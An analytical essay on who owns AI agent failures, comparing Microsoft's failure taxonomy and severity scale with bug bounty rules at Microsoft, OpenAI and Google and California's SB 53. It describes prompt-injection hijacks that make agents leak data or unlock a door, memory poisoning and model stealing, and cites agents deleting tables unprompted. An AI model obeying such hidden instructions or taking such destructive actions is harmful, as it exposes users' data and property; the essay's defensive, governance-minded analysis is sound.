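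Separate labels take longer to fill in, and some have to stay blank for a while, but they can let people classify an incident before they know its cause. When Hugging Face announced its break-in, it did not yet know who or what was behind it. Under Politano's rules, its staff could still have recorded the event as data exfiltration, because data had left the company, and the cause as "unknown".

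## Who owns a failure in each category

An incident record can leave the cause blank for a while, but somebody has to deal with the incident straight away. When people say that a team "owns" a failure, they may mean any of three things:

- Prevention. The owner designs the agent and its surroundings so that the failure is unlikely.
- Handling. The owner takes the report, decides how urgent it is and sees that somebody fixes the problem.
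- Answering for the harm. The owner explains the failure to the people it hurt and, if necessary, compensates them.

The manufacturer, the maintenance firm and the landlord may all share responsibility for a stuck lift. A failure in an AI agent can have just as many owners, since one company may have trained the model, another may have built the agent and a third may use it.

Bryan and colleagues do not name an owner in any of these senses. Among the groups they consulted inside Microsoft were the Security Response Center, which handles reports of security holes, and the Office of Responsible AI, but this doesn't show that each office owns one half of the table. Microsoft, OpenAI and Google do publish rules for handling reports, and these show how a category can decide where a failure goes.

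### From a list of failures to a severity scale

Microsoft's 2019 list divided failures into intentional and unintended ones and changed how its staff worked. Siva Kumar and colleagues tried out an early version with security and machine-learning teams across Microsoft and with 23 outside partners. They found that software developers and lawyers often equated the new failures with familiar attacks such as data theft. This can send a failure to the wrong people, since a team looking for a break-in won't find one in a case of model stealing.

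The list led to a threat-modelling guide for preventing failures and a "bug bar" for handling them. After reading the list, engineers could use the guide to work out which failures threatened their own system and what to do about them. Incident responders could use the bug bar to rate how serious a reported flaw was. Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) wrote it as a supplement to the bug bar that Microsoft already used for ordinary software, so staff could rate a poisoned model through the same process as any other flaw.

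Siva Kumar and colleagues also wrote for lawyers and policymakers, but offered them less. They hoped the categories would help these readers see which harms existing law does and doesn't cover.

The bug bar was for security issues, so Microsoft had names for the six unintended failures but apparently no ratings for them.

### What Microsoft's response centre accepts

Microsoft's response centre presented a newer classification for AI in *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* (2023). The current version divides reports into security vulnerabilities, which get a severity rating, and content-related issues, which are either in or out of scope and get no rating.

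| Reported problem | Microsoft's classification |
|---|---|
| An attacker's instructions make the system leak another user's data, and the victim does nothing | Critical |
| The same, but the victim has to click on something | Important |
| An attacker copies a confidential model by questioning it | Critical |
| An attacker recovers what another user typed | Important if the text is confidential, otherwise low |
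| An attacker works out whether a confidential record was in the training data | Moderate |
| Somebody gets the system to reveal its standing instructions | Not a vulnerability |
| The system gives some demographic groups worse service | Content-related issue, without a rating |

The security vulnerabilities all involve something an attacker could do. Content-related issues can result from "system malfunctions or malicious use", so they don't require an attacker. This split is close to the attacker rule but not identical, because Microsoft also counts some malicious uses as content-related issues, such as getting a model to make a crime much easier.

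Bias clearly fits Microsoft's content category for fairness, which covers unequal treatment, biased outcomes and reduced quality of service. This is very close to the taxonomy's own example of a safety failure. Hallucination does not clearly fit any of the content categories. The nearest one covers false content "created with the intent to deceive or manipulate public understanding", and the laboratory agent that invented a melting point had no such intent.

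An agent that deletes a table because it misread a request fits even less well, since it hasn't produced harmful content and nobody has attacked it. Someone reporting the deletion would not find it on either list. Microsoft acknowledges that its lists are incomplete and reserves the right to classify other cases as it sees fit, and its ordinary product support would presumably treat the deletion as a fault.

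Content-related issues are harder to prioritise because they have no ratings. Staff can see that a zero-click data leak is more urgent than a guess about training data, but the classification doesn't help them compare either with biased service. Their absence doesn't prove that Microsoft cares less about bias. A fair scale would be hard to write, since someone would have to decide whether slightly worse service for thousands of people is more serious than one vile message to a child. Microsoft also says the arrangement applies "at this stage".

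The rule on standing instructions conflicts slightly with the red team's experience, which led Microsoft to add the disclosure of such instructions to the taxonomy in 2026. The response centre can reasonably reply that it rates the resulting damage, and that leaked instructions do little damage by themselves. But a company that took both positions would be asking its testers to look for a weakness that it has no severity rating for.

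### Bug bounties

A bug bounty is a payment a company offers to outsiders who report flaws in its products. The rules have to specify which flaws count, so they are a good guide to which agent failures the company is ready to handle. They are a poor guide to slower failures, because an outsider may find a data leak in an afternoon but can't easily discover that a customer's finance staff have forgotten how to do the accounts.

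Microsoft ran a bounty for its 365 Copilot assistant from 17 February to 18 March 2026, open only to participants in a hacking event. It offered between $250 and $30,000, and a flaw had to be critical or important on the company's severity scales to qualify. Common exclusions were:

- Prompt injection that affects nobody except the attacker.
- Inaccurate or offensive answers.
- Denial of service, although the taxonomy counts a loss of availability as a security failure.
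- Flaws in an agent that a user has built insecurely.

The last exclusion suggests that Microsoft expects people who build their own agents to prevent such failures themselves. Researchers can still report inaccurate or offensive answers through the response centre's portal by choosing "AI derived harm" as the type of impact. Both kinds of report therefore go through the same portal, and the sender labels which kind each one is.

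OpenAI has two bounties. Infosecurity Magazine reported in March 2026 that the one for security had rewarded 409 vulnerabilities since April 2023. That month OpenAI (2026) added one for safety, which accepts issues that could cause real harm "even if they don't meet the criteria for a security vulnerability". It covers three kinds of agent failure:

- Text from an attacker takes over a victim's agent and makes it do something harmful or leak the user's information.
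- An agent does something forbidden on OpenAI's own website, at scale.
- An agent does something else that could be harmful. The report must show that the harm is plausible and material.

OpenAI thus accepts prompt injection under safety, while Bryan and colleagues list it under security. Flaws that let people use data or features beyond their permissions belong in OpenAI's security bounty. Staff from both programmes review the submissions and can move a report from one to the other. OpenAI's rule on other harmful actions is unusual because it doesn't mention an attacker, so an agent that deleted a user's table by mistake could qualify.

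A hijack must work at least half the time to qualify. If OpenAI counted each email separately, the poisoning attack on the taxonomy's email assistant would have fallen short at its original success rate of 40% and qualified only after the change to the assistant's instructions. The threshold makes reports easier to verify, but a 40% success rate is enough for an attacker. If each email had an independent 40% chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak in five emails would be about 92% (1 − 0.6⁵).

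Google used to handle reports about AI under a bounty for abuse. TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* quotes two of its security engineering managers acknowledging "confusion" about how the company dealt with AI-related abuse. In October 2025, Google therefore set up a separate AI bounty with one set of rules for abuse and security. Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025) describe this in *How we’re securing the AI frontier* as a way to simplify reporting. One panel reviews all the rewards and pays the highest amount available under either heading, so choosing the wrong heading doesn't reduce a researcher's reward.

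The largest standard reward in Google's AI bug bounty program is for attacks that change a victim's account or data in one of Google's main products, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. Google probably pays for prompt injections that cause an action or a leak, and excludes those that only change what the AI writes. SecurityWeek reports that Google excludes prompt injection, but OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* gives a hidden prompt that makes Google Home unlock a door as an example of a qualifying flaw.

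For harmful content, Google asks people to use the feedback button in the product. Kotsovinos and Flynn explain that the button records details such as the model version, which the AI safety teams need to diagnose the behaviour and retrain the model. This is a good practical reason to separate the channels, but it means the reporter has to decide whether they have found a content problem or a vulnerability before anyone at Google has looked at it.

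| Failure | Microsoft's Copilot bounty | OpenAI's safety bounty | Google's AI bounty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hidden instruction makes an agent leak a user's data | Eligible if critical or important | Eligible if it works at least half the time | Eligible |
| An agent does serious damage with no attacker | No obvious place | Eligible if the harm is plausible and material | Not among the reported categories |
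| The AI gives an offensive answer | No reward; report as "AI derived harm" | Rude language from a jailbreak is out of scope | No reward; use the feedback button |
| An attack puts the service out of action | Normally no reward | Not mentioned | Eligible if persistent |

The three companies also tend to disregard harm that people could do without the AI. OpenAI excludes jailbreaks that produce information anyone could find with a search engine. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* excluded using AI to do something possible with other tools. Microsoft's content category for chemical, biological and nuclear material is limited to information that isn't readily available. This test doesn't depend on whether a report concerns safety or security.

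### Controls that serve both categories

Handling failures by category may make sense, but most of the controls Bryan and colleagues recommend would prevent both safety and security failures. The table pairs each control with one safety entry and one security entry from the taxonomy, based on an interpretation of the entries.

| Control | Security entry | Safety entry |
|---|---|---|
| Identity: each agent has its own identity and permissions | Agent impersonation | Insufficient transparency and accountability |
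| Memory hardening: limits on what enters an agent's memory | Memory poisoning | Bias amplification |
| Control of execution flow: steps or checks that an agent cannot skip | Agent flow manipulation | Prioritization leading to user safety issues |
| Isolation: limits on what an agent can reach | Insufficient isolation | Misinterpretation of instructions |
| Interface design: clear requests and explanations | Human-in-the-loop bypass | Insufficient intelligibility for meaningful consent |
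| Logging: records of what happened | Targeted knowledge base poisoning | Harms of allocation |
| Injection defences: ways to stop an agent following hidden instructions | XPIA | None directly |

Some controls help prevent both safety and security failures. An agent without permission to delete whole tables can't delete them, whether an attacker or a vague request led it to try.

Other controls need different settings for safety and security failures. If a company requires outside approval for changes to an agent's memory, a reviewer with a security background would stop "forward all email about the code to this address". But the reviewer might well approve a note that the user thinks women make bad managers, because it contains no instruction, although it could lead to bias amplification. Safety and security teams can therefore share the approval step, but they need to agree on what the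 reviewer should look for.

Safety and security failures also require different logs. To trace a leak, a security team needs to know which agent sent which file to whom. An employee who goes to court over an unfair bonus wants to know why the agent chose somebody else, which a list of its actions won't explain. Bias may show only across hundreds of decisions, so the company must also keep the records for longer. But those records contain personal information, so keeping more of them gives an intruder more to steal.

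Injection defences are the exception, because the taxonomy classes even unfair treatment as a security failure if a hidden instruction causes it.

Some safety entries need measures that a security engineer is unlikely to think of. A finance director can prevent organizational knowledge loss by having staff close the books by hand once a quarter. Someone with authority over working hours has to decide whose evenings a scheduling agent may disturb. In both cases, the manager whose department uses the agent is the natural owner of the failure.

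For prevention, it seems more sensible to assign an owner to each control than to each category. One team could run the memory store for everybody, with advice from people who understand attacks and bias.

### Advice by job in the 2026 revision

At the end of its 2026 post, Microsoft organises its advice by job:

- People who operate or defend agents should list every outside component each agent uses, check agents' identities by cryptography, test for the seven new failures and review approval steps.
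- People who build agents should use the taxonomy for threat modelling, one failure at a time.
- Red teamers should test whole systems with attacks of several steps, because tests of the model alone won't find failures such as one agent gaining false authority over another.
- Security engineers should design in the checks on components and identities from the start, since adding them after launch costs substantially more.

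This advice is the closest Microsoft comes to naming owners, and it is almost entirely about prevention. It gives operators steps to take this quarter but has nothing specific for interface designers, responsible-AI staff, lawyers or the managers who decide to use an agent. It addresses a narrower group than the 2025 launch post did.

Microsoft tells operators to audit the human approval step "as a security control". Besides the measures against consent fatigue, it recommends splitting up requests that bundle several actions and requiring more approval for actions that are hard to undo. If a company follows this advice, its security team will probably check the wording of approval requests. That may be the best outcome, because security teams often have the authority to delay a launch. But the audit also needs to cover whether an ordinary user would understand the request, and a team trained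 to look for attacks could easily leave this out.

### The case for separate owners

Safety and security staff know different things. As Qi and colleagues describe it, safety work deals fairly directly with the damage AI may do to society, so it often requires an understanding of people and institutions as well as technology. Security work concentrates on protecting a particular system, sometimes without much attention to the harm a breach would cause. It requires people who can think like an attacker and build defences that still work after attackers adapt. Few people are good at both, so a company that assigns both jobs to everyone may do neither well.

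Safety staff can usually judge risk from how often failures have happened in the past, while security staff plan for the worst case. Qi and colleagues add that attackers keep changing their methods, whereas accidental failures are fairly stable once identified.

Suppose an agent sends 100,000 letters a month and about ten go to the wrong address. A safety team can change the software and see whether the number falls over the next month or two, or it might decide that ten is tolerable and move on. A security team has to ask whether somebody could choose which letters go to the wrong address. If so, the number could be zero this month and 5,000 the next, so the average would be useless.

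Governments have long treated safety and security as separate subjects. Qi and colleagues note that countries negotiated nuclear safety and nuclear security separately, and that information sharing, law and policy developed differently for each. In AI, the US National Science Foundation funded a programme on safe learning systems that expressly excluded research on protecting them from adversarial attacks, while DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, funded defences against such attacks. Separate budgets prevent either subject from using up the money meant for the other.

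Separating safety and security also has a drawback, which worries Qi and colleagues more. They imagine academics who call for "AI safety" rules and assume these include security. Policymakers used to the narrower meaning then write rules that leave security out. Something similar could happen in a company if its safety and security teams each assumed the other had dealt with a problem. Qi and colleagues want people to consider both aims explicitly, and they cite the International Atomic Energy Agency's suggestion that the nuclear safety and security communities work together more. They make a good case for having both kinds of expertise, but a company can do that without dividing its incidents into two sets.

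### One leak in two firms

Suppose an insurance company uses an agent to prepare claim files. The agent asks a clerk, "Share the file with the review group?" and the clerk clicks yes. The group still includes an outside assessor whose contract ended in the spring, so she receives the medical details of 40 customers. She writes to the company to point out the mistake.

If the company has separate teams for security and safety, the assessor's message probably goes to security, because it concerns a leak. The security team finds no intruder, and the clerk had permission to approve the original message, so the team concludes that there was no attack and passes the case to the responsible-AI team, which usually deals with biased or offensive answers. That team sees that the request was unclear and asks the product's designers to change it, but it has no access to the mailing groups and can't remove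 the assessor from them. Meanwhile, nobody has asked her to delete the files, because each team thinks the other has.

The same request could also help an attacker, who could get their own address into the review group and receive the next set of files as soon as a clerk clicked yes. The security team was looking for an attack that had already happened, so it closed its case without finding this risk.

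In a company with one incident team, one person handles the message. She asks the assessor to delete the files, removes the assessor from the group and stops the agent from sending anything outside the company until its requests show the full list of recipients. Then she looks for the cause of the leak, bringing in a designer for the wording and an access specialist for the mailing groups. Her work that day is the same whether the leak was a safety failure or a security failure.

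The single team does less well when a customer complains that the agent settles claims more slowly for people with foreign names. If the team is mainly security people, they may look for a tampered file, find none and close the case. To investigate properly, they would need to compare many claims that are alike except for the names, which takes time and some statistical skill. The complaint may also wait a long time if the company rates leaks by severity but leaves bias unrated, as Microsoft's response centre does.

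These invented examples suggest that the danger lies in the handover between teams, though a badly run single team would be worse than two good ones that talk to each other. A company can reduce the danger by having one place to report failures, several kinds of specialist to call on, and one named person responsible for each case until the problem is fixed, whichever team does the work. The first steps can then depend on what has gone wrong, which people usually know at once, and the specialists can join when the cause becomes clearer.

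The large AI companies have some of these arrangements. OpenAI's two bounty teams can pass reports to each other, and Google has a single reward panel. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) describes an incident response programme for cases when AI systems "fall short or are misused", which covers accidents as well as attacks. None of this shows that reports don't get lost. OpenAI, for example, announced that it might reroute reports but did not explain who is responsible for a report after it moves.

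### Who answers for the harm

The 40 customers in the insurance example gave their medical details to the company and will probably expect it to answer for the leak, whichever team was responsible. Inside the company, the obvious person to hold responsible is whoever decided to use the agent for claims, since that person could have chosen a different process. If the company bought the agent from a supplier, the two may argue over who pays, and their contract will probably matter more than any taxonomy.

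Lawmakers can also draw the line between safety and security differently. California's SB 53, a law on the developers of the most powerful AI models, passed on 29 September 2025 (LegiScan, *CA SB53*, 2025). Its definition of a "critical safety incident" starts with unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and also covers changing or stealing them (California Legislature, *California SB 53*, 2025). Most engineers would call such access a security breach.

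According to the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill, the definition covers such a security breach only if it "results in death or bodily injury". It also covers loss of control over a model that kills or injures somebody, whether or not there was an attacker.

If a thief copies the weights of a developer's confidential model, the theft is immediately a security failure under Microsoft's 2025 definition. On Microsoft's severity scale, copying such a model by querying it is critical. If nobody is hurt, the theft does not meet the part of SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident that covers weights. It may become one if somebody later uses the stolen model to cause a death, months after the security team closed the case. The developer would then need the records of that case and somebody who remembers it.
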